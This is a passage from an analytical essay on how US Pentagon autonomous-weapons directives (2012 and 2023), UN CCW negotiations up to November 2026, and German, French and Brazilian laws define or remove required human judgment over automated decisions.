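Gubrud saw this division of duties as a legal strategy that put the policy in a strong defensive position. Opponents of autonomous weapons argued that a computer cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the law of war requires. If the weapon's design leaves room for human judgment, the Pentagon can reply that commanders and operators are responsible for complying with the law. The human's role may then be to bear responsibility for an attack without having chosen its particular target.

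### Three permitted classes

Three kinds of weapon use need only the ordinary approvals that apply to any new weapon.

| Type of weapon | Use allowed without senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Lethal or non-lethal force, with no general limit on the kind of target |
| Human-supervised autonomous | Local defence of crewed bases and platforms, such as ships, against sudden or massed attacks, but without selecting humans as targets |
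| Autonomous | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment |

If a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone or other unmanned platform has a failed or degraded link to its operator, it must not select and attack new targets by itself. It may still attack targets that an authorised operator selected earlier. For example, a drone that loses contact after its operator has chosen two radar stations may strike both, but not a third.

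The rule makes sense as a safeguard against semi-autonomous weapons becoming autonomous when they lose contact with their operators. Without it, a weapon could be classified as semi-autonomous but pick its own targets whenever the link broke, and an enemy would try to break the link.

The bar on selecting humans limits only what supervised defensive weapons may do under ordinary approval, and is not a general ban on machines that target people. An operator may select a person as the target of a semi-autonomous weapon. A supervised gun that picked out intruders at a base fence would not qualify for ordinary approval, but the department could still submit it for senior review. The directive leaves unclear whether attacking a crewed aircraft counts as selecting a human.

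Gubrud summed up the default scheme as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." He thought it reflected some sensitivity to the danger of robots attacking people. But he expected the strongest pressure for an arms race to come from machines fighting machines, which the scheme does little to restrain.

### Senior review and its waiver

Three officials must approve any other use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. An unsupervised weapon that hunts tanks would need this review because it uses lethal force.

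Before development, the officials must make sure that

- the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment,
- the weapon will finish its attacks in the intended time, or stop or ask for input,
- the design minimises the likelihood or consequences of failures and loss of control,
- plans exist for realistic testing, and
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must confirm that the weapon, its controls and its crews' training have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgment and use it lawfully. They also check the safety mechanisms, test results, training and controls, and lawyers review the weapon again.

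The three officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive all the requirements of the senior review except the legal one "in cases of urgent military operational need". The directive does not define "urgent", and Human Rights Watch warned that officials could interpret the word broadly. The group called the waiver a loophole that could allow the Pentagon to field lethal autonomous weapons without certain testing and design safeguards.

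Read literally, the waiver is somewhat narrower than that. It covers the requirements in the enclosure on senior review, but not the main text, which contains the "appropriate levels" clause and a general duty to test every weapon. With a waiver, the department would still have to design for human judgment and test the system, but senior officials would not check that it had done so. Losing that check is still serious, because the standard is vague and these officials would otherwise decide what it means in a particular case.

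### Horowitz's argument that there was never a loop rule

The word "loop" does not appear in the 2012 directive. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that American policy on conventional weapons never required a human in the loop, and that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. Horowitz, a political scientist, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for its reissue in 2023, so his account is good evidence of the intentions behind the newer text, whose section numbers he cites, but weaker evidence of those behind the 2012 text.

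He defines appropriate human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force, which keeps someone accountable and keeps the attack lawful. In his examples, the decision gets further and further from the shot.

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that the Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. Commanders exercise judgment when they authorise the gun for the ship's defence, and the operator does so when turning on the automatic mode. The system does not need senior review because it is defensive.

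Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile with AI targeting, in a battle where communications have failed. A commander has authorised force and an operator launches the missile, which turns on its seeker, finds a target with an image-recognition algorithm and destroys it. Nobody can call it back. Horowitz compares it to the existing AIM-120 missile, which also searches with its own seeker, and says the difference is a smarter seeker. The two could also differ under the 2012 definitions. The AI missile would be semi-autonomous if the operator had selected the enemy aircraft, or a specific group of them, but autonomous and subject to senior review if the algorithm chose among whatever it found.

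His harder case is a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, a drone designed to fly alongside a crewed jet. In the version now planned, a human pilot oversees the use of force. A later one might be ordered to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone, then identify them and launch its missiles on its own. The only human judgment would be the commander's decision to authorise force and send the aircraft on that mission, and the commander would be accountable for the result. Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be harder still, since it would meet more varied situations and targets. It would probably need more human oversight and a narrower mission.

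The examples support his claim that the loop vocabulary misdescribes weapons that the military has used for decades. After launching a homing missile, an operator may have no more control over it than over a shell, yet few people would deny that somebody decided to fire it. But the examples also show how little the standard can require. By the time the aircraft attacks the bombers, the account no longer mentions an operator, and one commander's order covers every missile. Every military operation begins with an order from somebody, so on this reading most of what the standard requires comes from the word "informed". The commander must know how the weapon behaves, and the testing and training rules exist to provide that knowledge.

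Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons, for which American policy explicitly commits to a human in the loop, so the government was evidently able to write such a rule when it wanted one.

### Why critics saw a loop requirement and a moratorium

Human Rights Watch read the same text differently in 2013. It praised the Pentagon for recognising a "basic requirement" that a human be in the loop for decisions to use lethal force, and said the directive effectively imposed a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, with possible waivers.

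The first of these readings has a reasonable basis. Human Rights Watch treated "semi-autonomous" as the Pentagon's name for a weapon with a human in the loop. Apart from weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms, only semi-autonomous weapons may use lethal force under ordinary approval. Taken alone, the permitted classes therefore come close to a requirement for a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch was also willing to accept the defensive exception, because it regarded systems such as Phalanx as automatic and not fully autonomous.

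The disagreement is about weapons outside the permitted classes. Human Rights Watch read the limit to non-lethal force as a prohibition that senior review could waive. Horowitz says that the policy prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and only adds a review for some. The wording favours Horowitz, because weapons outside the classes "must be approved", as under a licensing rule, and the directive lists what the approving officials have to check. Gubrud drew the same conclusion within a week of the directive's release. He wrote that it did not rule out lethal autonomous weapons that attack people, and that the separate guidelines for approving them suggested that approval would not be extraordinary.

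An article from AFCEA, a military communications association, also described the supposed moratorium on developing fully autonomous lethal weapons as lasting ten years. The number probably comes from the directive's expiry clause. The department had to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years, or it would lapse on 21 November 2022. But the clause did not require officials to refuse approvals before that date, and a lapse would have removed the extra review along with the rest of the directive.

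Critics correctly noted that the directive did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which was carrying out its own drone strikes, and that it allowed foreign sales under existing procedures. Human Rights Watch also doubted that any test could reproduce an enemy who changes tactics, so the required proof of reliability might be impossible to obtain. If officials took that requirement seriously, it could block a weapon more effectively than the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

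According to Horowitz, many people inside the Pentagon also thought the 2012 directive banned autonomous weapons. He argues that such misunderstandings discouraged the services from developing them. The directive may have restrained the military more than its wording required.

### From each engagement to design and command

The directive did not replace a binding human-in-the-loop rule for conventional weapons, because the earlier documents contained only forecasts and plans. Particular weapons may have had stricter operating procedures or rules of engagement. In 2011 a human chose every target that an armed drone attacked, but the department had not required this practice. It had only said, in 2009 and again in 2011, how long it expected the practice to last.

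The directive was stricter than the binding rules known to have existed before it. The law of war and ordinary weapons approval already applied, and the directive added a design standard, a rule on lost communications and two rounds of senior review for most lethal autonomous weapons.

The department's stated position on human control did become looser, though. The roadmaps described a human who decides to fire and chooses the individual target, while the directive describes a weapon designed to let commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force.

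Suppose the Army wanted an unmanned aircraft that would search a ten-kilometre square for an hour and attack any tank it found. This would contradict the expectation of 2011, since no human would choose the individual tanks. The directive would require the three senior officials to review the aircraft, because it would be a lethal autonomous weapon outside the permitted classes. If they concluded that a commander who sets the area, the hour and the type of target is exercising an appropriate level of judgment, they could approve the aircraft to attack without an operator's approval for each attack.

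## The 2023 directive and the dispute over "meaningful human control", 2013–2026

The 2012 directive lasted ten years and was amended once, in May 2017, to update office names and references. On 25 January 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks replaced it with a new version under the same number. The Pentagon cited new technology, changes in its own structure and a changed security environment, but said the core of the directive "remains unchanged" (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

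The central sentence, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, stayed the same. Scharre (2023) writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that changing this phrase would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

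Much of the text around that sentence changed, and not all in one direction.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who can intervene | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person | None |
| Weapons that need only ordinary approval | A list of permitted uses | A list of exemptions from senior review | Clearer, much the same in substance |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Must not pick new targets after losing contact | Exempt only if they have no autonomous mode | Slightly looser |
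| Supervised weapons defending bases and crewed platforms | Static or onboard defence | Networked defence as well | Looser |
| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt | Looser |
| What supervised defensive weapons may target | Anything except humans | "Materiel targets" | Much the same |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Stricter |
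| Modified versions of approved weapons | No specific rule on a new review | New review if they differ substantially | Stricter |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
| Artificial intelligence | No separate rules | Ethical principles and extra tests | Stricter |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four | Looser |

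### From permitted uses to exemptions

The 2012 version listed weapons that "may be used" with ordinary approval, and some readers thought it banned any weapon not on the list. The 2023 version reverses the order, first requiring senior review for autonomous weapons and then listing the exempt uses. Officials work through the questions on a new flow chart, which ends in either permission to proceed or the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." Scharre considers the review largely unchanged in essence, but the new order makes it much harder to mistake for a moratorium.

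A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it is not meant to work autonomously in any mode. The directive also defines "specific target group", which is used to determine whether a weapon is semi-autonomous. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the text. Under the 2012 wording, the makers of an aircraft that searches a ten-kilometre square for tanks might have argued that the operator had already selected every tank of a certain model in the square as a target group. The 2023 definition rules that argument out, so the aircraft counts as autonomous and needs senior review.

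The 2023 directive widened the exemptions from senior review for defensive weapons. The 2012 version exempted a supervised autonomous weapon if it defended a crewed base or was on board the crewed platform it defended. Scharre explains that this kept people near the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version adds "networked defense", in which the weapon may be away from what it defends. For example, an interceptor battery on a distant hill could protect a base while its operator watched over a data link, and nobody would be close enough to switch it off if the link failed.

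The directive also adds an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre gives the example of Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, which the department could now put on an uncrewed ship without special approval. The exemption for bases and crewed platforms covers only local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but Scharre points out that the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. As worded, a supervised gun defending an uncrewed boat could fire at a single slow-moving vessel under ordinary approval, but the same gun on a crewed ship would need special approval to do so.

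Both additions soften the directive by exempting more weapons from senior officials' approval. An operator must still be able to stop the attack, and the general standard of human judgment still applies.

### Operators, human targets and lost links

The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition drops "human", and "human-supervised" weapons have become "operator-supervised". The operator must still be human, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Scharre concludes that there is no need to worry about "bots controlling bots". The change is therefore not a softening, but without that one line in the glossary, the directive could be read as allowing software to be the operator.

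The 2023 directive keeps the bar on selecting humans as targets but rewords it. The 2012 text allowed supervised defensive weapons to attack targets "with the exception of selecting humans", while the new text allows them to attack "materiel targets", meaning equipment. Scharre says the substance is the same and gives aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples of permitted targets. The 2012 text left unclear whether attacking a crewed aircraft meant selecting a human. The new wording seems to permit such an attack, since an aircraft is equipment even with people inside. As before, an autonomous weapon that targets people can be submitted for senior review.

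By contrast, the 2023 directive has no direct counterpart to the rule on lost communications. In the earlier example, that rule kept a drone that had lost contact with its operator from attacking a third radar station when the operator had chosen only two.

Under the 2023 text, a drone that its makers intend to go on to a third station has an autonomous mode, so it loses its exemption and must undergo senior review. This makes little practical difference, because senior officials could also consider a weapon that did not meet the rule in 2012. Deleting the old rule matters more for a drone that selects the third station by mistake, which the rule required designers to prevent. The new text requires them to minimise failures in general, and lists "communications degradation" among the causes. A weapon that cannot complete an attack as its commander intended must also stop or request further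 input. This is a mild softening, since general safeguards replaced a specific one.

### New safeguards and an easier waiver

The new directive's strictest addition is a limit on the geographic area of an attack. It keeps the old limit on time and also adds other relevant constraints. Scharre takes this to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that have no limits on time and geography. Before development begins, senior officials must also check that the weapon's way of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

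An approved weapon needs a new review if the department changes its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, or if the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. Acquisition rules must require a written finding for each weapon that skips the review. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check, which makes it less likely that a weapon will miss a review because nobody asked about it.

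The 2023 directive also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. "Responsible" adds little about the human's role, since it requires only "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The technology in a weapon must also be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain it.

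A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review and supports the officials who conduct that review, but it does not make the decision. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes Horowitz, then head of the office that handles review requests, as saying that cyber systems remained outside the directive, as in 2012.

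The 2023 directive loosened the standard of proof. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected against a realistic enemy. Now they must "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Under a new passage in the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. The new wording may be more accurate, because no test programme can ensure that a weapon will never fail, but it also gives officials who want to approve a weapon an easier standard to meet.

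The 2023 directive made it easier to request a waiver of the senior review. The 2012 clause joined the three reviewing officials with "and", so all three apparently had to ask the Deputy Secretary together. The 2023 clause lists four officials joined by "or", so in theory, Scharre writes, any one of them can ask without the others' agreement. The condition for a waiver also changed slightly, from "urgent military operational need" to "urgent military need".

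The 2023 waiver clause omits the 2012 clause's exception for legal review, but the review remains mandatory. A separate paragraph requires it for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the services buy or modify, and the waiver does not apply to that paragraph, to the standard of human judgment or to the duty to test. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior officials' check that the lawyers have done their review.

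### Was it only a clarification?

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic reviewed the new text and concluded that it revised the policy without radically changing it. They welcomed the geographic limits but objected to several wording changes. Some of these objections deserve more weight than others.

One objection was that replacing "shall" with "will" could turn a duty into a prediction. A Pentagon official said at a briefing for campaign groups that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide. The guide does tell writers not to use "shall", so this objection is weak.

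The 2023 directive also deleted several references to "control". The old text aimed to prevent "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the new one refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Both phrases are about outsiders taking over a weapon, so the change takes no power away from the operator. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires "operator control" over the choice of targets. The official said the department had removed the word for technical accuracy and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. But the deletions also fit the position of the United States in international meetings, where it had repeatedly objected to the word "control".

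Human Rights Watch also worried about the definition of an "unintended engagement". The 2012 text covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 text covers force "against" them. On the group's reading, a strike that hits its intended target but also damages a nearby power line would no longer count as an unintended engagement. The official replied that the department had meant to broaden the term. The rest of the definition partly supports him, because it explicitly includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

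The objection to "sufficient confidence" is stronger. Human Rights Watch found the phrase six times in the new directive and nowhere in the old one. Scharre, who views the new directive much more favorably, agrees that the wording is softer.

The Pentagon described the update as leaving the core unchanged, which is fair for the standard of human judgment and the basic definitions but incomplete for the directive as a whole. The update softened the policy through exemptions for networked defence and uncrewed vehicles, an easier waiver and a looser standard of proof. But it also tightened the policy through geographic limits, new reviews for modified weapons and a definition of a specific target group.

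The practical effect of these changes is hard to judge. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review, and the official at the 2023 briefing declined to comment on individual weapons. The more important effect may have been on officials who had avoided the process because they did not understand it. Experts told Breaking Defense that the new version turned a vague review into a procedure people could follow, without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch saw this clarity as a risk because more specific procedures may help the department develop autonomous weapons faster.

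### What advocates of meaningful human control want

The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude nominal control. In comments on a draft treaty text, Article 36 (2024) supported treating a weapon as autonomous even if a person has nominal input after activating it, because states could otherwise use that input as a loophole.

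Human Rights Watch asks for three rules:

- a ban on weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control,
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and
- duties to make sure that people use all other autonomous weapons only with meaningful human control.

A person can exercise control partly by limiting where, when and against what a weapon operates, so advocates of meaningful human control do not necessarily demand that an operator approve every shot. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that the user must understand how the system functions. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" to "judgment" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical act needed to prevent harm.

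The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It argues in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks. The people at risk include civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

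The two standards can lead to similar decisions about the aircraft that hunts tanks. Its commander sets the area, the hour and the type of target, and tanks are military by nature. If the commander also understood the aircraft well enough to predict its effects, some advocates might accept it, and senior Pentagon officials could approve it. If the aircraft hunted soldiers on foot instead, the advocates would want it banned, while the directive would only require senior review.

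### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

The United States objects to "control" partly because the word suggests hands-on operation, which is not how the automatic guns and homing missiles in Horowitz's examples work. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government defends "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within a single weapon. It adds that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

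The United States also opposes new law on the subject. Like Russia, it argues that existing law is sufficient, according to bdnews24 (2026). In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty, but Human Rights Watch reports that the idea won little support. Supporters of a treaty respond that the law of war binds states and individuals, not machines, which may leave gaps in accountability when a machine chooses the target.

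Critics have some grounds for calling "meaningful human control" vague, but the complaint applies equally to the American phrase, since the directive has never defined "appropriate" levels of human judgment. The more important difference is that the advocates' proposals would make a weapon without meaningful human control illegal, while the directive lets Pentagon officials decide how much judgment is appropriate and lets the department rewrite the rule.

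### The wording in the UN drafts, 2013–2025

The dispute has taken place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. In November 2013, states agreed to hold talks on autonomous weapons. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

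In 2023 the member states told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the experts could draft rules without first agreeing on whether to make them binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put the elements into a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks.

The phrase for the human role changed several times. The July 2024 draft called for "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which Article 36 treated as another name for meaningful human control. By February 2025 the phrase was "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Article 36 (2025) welcomed that draft's structure, which combined a prohibition with a duty to ensure such control.

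In May 2025 the chair put "judgement" before "control" in the compromise phrase, which contained each side's preferred word. Its qualifier, "context-appropriate", served much the same purpose as "appropriate levels" in the Pentagon's directive. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that he also asked states whether they meant direct control, or whether a person could exercise it indirectly before the weapon selected its target. The United States had long fought to keep the indirect option open.

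The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gave the phrase more content than the directive gives to "appropriate levels". It listed measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control:

- Weapons operate under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
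- The system cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only "military objects".

The list overlaps with the 2023 directive on time, area and deactivation. It differs in limiting the number of attacks and restricting targets to military objects. It was only a recommendation, because the draft said states "should" take these measures.

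Supporters of a treaty saw this draft as a step back from the early 2025 version. It did not explicitly ban systems that inherently lack human control, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for such a ban. The group cared more about the ban than about the exact term for control. It also objected to the deletion of a clause calling for weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for their use.

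### The expert group's last session, September 2026

Negotiators restored some of this in the draft report of July 2026. The ICRC welcomed its requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and its detailed measures for human judgement and control. But the draft no longer included the restriction to objects that are military by nature, and it did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC wanted both in a future treaty, but still thought the draft strong enough to start negotiations. Support for negotiating grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

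The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after heavy late changes that *The Washington Post* later reconstructed from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarises the newspaper's findings for China's state news agency Xinhua. American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of clauses that required weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, asked users to consider ethics, and called for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. They did so in a closed meeting, without UN cameras or civil society observers. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, places the changes in the final 15 hours.

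The dropped clause on human review presumably concerned targets that people approve in advance, rather than imposing a general requirement for a human in the loop. Under the group's definition, a lethal autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target without intervention by its human operator, so a weapon whose operator checked every target before it fired would fall outside the definition.

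The draft had never bound anyone, so the deletions were not, strictly speaking, a softening of a human-decision requirement. They more closely resemble the EU's decision to drop "predominantly" from the GDPR, where negotiators also refused a stricter rule. Yet the Pentagon's own directive contained similar provisions, such as the principle that AI should be reliable and traceable. The United States resisted internationally some of what it required of its own forces, under a directive that President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update in June. One likely reason is that a department can waive or rewrite its own policy but not a treaty.

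States disagreed about the definition itself. Earlier drafts had described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, while the final text refers to components "operating together". The chair said the two phrases meant the same thing, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) disputes this. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the devices that find, confirm and attack a target may change from one strike to the next. The new wording, together with the word "capable", could make the definition broader than in the earlier drafts by including a sensor merely because it might supply data to an autonomous weapon.

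Supporters of a treaty still chose to build on the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate", November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was to decide whether to negotiate. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, saw broad political support for international controls because 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

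A clear majority at the conference backed negotiations at first. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then weakened:

1. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Alternatives included "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
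3. On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
4. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to both American and Russian opposition. According to Løvold, both countries weakened the text during the week, but it was Russia that refused the word "negotiate" in the last hours. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

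Løvold criticizes the outcome, though others might see some value in states having agreed to keep drafting. The mandate does not say whether the instrument will be binding or require human control. States could still adopt it as a binding protocol at a later meeting, but the United States or Russia could again block it there.

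## Statutes that removed or reassigned the required human, 2016–2022

Several legislatures and the parties to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic openly amended legal requirements for human decision-making. Germany, France and Brazil changed their laws on automated decisions between 2017 and 2019. The Convention, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, changed in 2016 and again in 2022. Australia started in 2001, with deeming clauses that make a computer's decision count as the minister's. In 2018 an Australian court had to rule on what counts as a decision when no such clause applies.

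### Germany: automation where there is nothing to weigh

German administrative law did not explicitly require an official to decide each case. The Administrative Procedure Act defines an administrative act, such as a permit or a fee notice, as a measure by which an authority settles an individual case. That left some doubt about whether a notice that no official had seen qualified. According to the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling, older rules on automated notices exempted authorities from the duties to hear the person first, meet formal requirements and give reasons. But those rules did not settle whether a machine could issue the whole act alone.

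Since 1 January 2017, Section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, as reproduced by LexMea, has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic equipment if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to close a restaurant that has broken hygiene rules. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a case meets a condition, as when examiners grade an oral examination.

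The section was part of a law to modernise tax procedure, an area in which authorities send notices in bulk. The legislative materials presented it mainly as a clarification that a notice issued by a machine was an administrative act like any other, so the recipient could challenge it in the same way. Full automation would require specific permission, which would limit it to suitable procedures.

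Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters issue broadcasting-fee notices fully automatically, under the same condition about discretion and assessment. The fee is a flat sum per household, so an official who checked each notice would have little to decide.

People can still bring an official into some automated procedures. Another amendment in the same tax law requires an authority that uses automatic equipment to consider relevant facts a person reports, even if the program would not have picked them up. Under the tax code, a machine may assess the tax unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and a taxpayer can provide such a reason by writing in a designated free-text field of the tax return.

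Some German scholars think section 35a is too strict about discretion because it reserves even routine discretionary decisions for officials. For example, an authority that may waive late fees might have a guideline of always waiving the first one. A program could apply that guideline, and the authority would need an official only if something unusual had happened, such as a flood.

Section 35a softened German law if the old law required an official to take some part in every act, because it removed that requirement for routine cases. If full automation was already lawful, the section tightened the law by adding two conditions.

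### France: an exception for the administration

In 1978, France banned decisions based solely on an automated profile. Its data protection law of June 2018 kept this ban and the stricter one for courts, but added an exception for individual administrative decisions, such as the award of a benefit.

The government presented the change as an exchange in which authorities could automate more and people would get guarantees about information, appeals and the data used. Members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, who sponsored a committee amendment objected that the bill provided for more administrative profiling. They asked for citizens to oversee the algorithms, at first as an experiment, to guard against discriminatory bias.

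Bruno Retailleau and other senators referred the law to the Constitutional Council on 16 May 2018. They argued that an authority using self-learning algorithms would give up its own power to set the rules, because the program would apply criteria that nobody had adopted or published. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the exception, relying on the conditions that came with it:

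- The decision must mention that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing protected secrets, it may not decide by algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data.
- The authority must have enough control over the algorithm and its development to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case.

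The Council ruled that an algorithm may not be the sole basis for an administrative decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. It derived this limit, which the statute did not state explicitly, from the last condition.

This does not rule out all machine learning. A department could train a model on old benefit claims, then freeze, test and approve it, so that it no longer revised its own rules. Using it would still be unlawful if the department couldn't explain in detail how the model had processed a particular claimant's case, which is difficult with many such models. A program that adjusted its criteria every night based on that day's claims would be unlawful unless an official validated each new version.

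A French authority cannot avoid all of its duties by involving a clerk in an automated decision. According to Vie publique, the French government's public information site, authorities have duties even when an algorithm only helps to make an individual administrative decision, whether or not it processes personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower in this respect because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

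The 2018 law softened the French rule by letting authorities fully automate what had previously required a person. The Council left this exception in place but interpreted it so that fewer programs qualify.

### Brazil: three words deleted

Article 20 of Brazil's original data protection law, the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), gave people a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed "por pessoa natural", by a natural person. The law never prohibited such decisions, and this was the article's only human-decision requirement. The government and Congress fought over the phrase during the following fourteen months.

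| Date | Step | Who must carry out the review |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Original law | A natural person |
| December 2018 | Provisional measure 869 deletes the three words | Nobody in particular |
| Mid-2019 | Congress adds a new paragraph to the bill confirming the measure | A natural person, under rules that the data protection authority would adapt to the company |
| 8 July 2019 | The president vetoes that paragraph | Nobody in particular |
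| 2 October 2019 | Congress keeps the veto | Nobody in particular |

A provisional measure is a presidential decree that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute. Congress converted this one in the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), but tried to restore the human reviewer in the process.

The reasons for the veto are in the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019). The economy and science ministries, the federal comptroller and the central bank had all recommended the veto. The president argued that opening every solely automated decision to human review would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of startups. He said the requirement would also affect credit risk analysis, leaving consumers with less credit on worse terms, and would in turn affect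 inflation and monetary policy.

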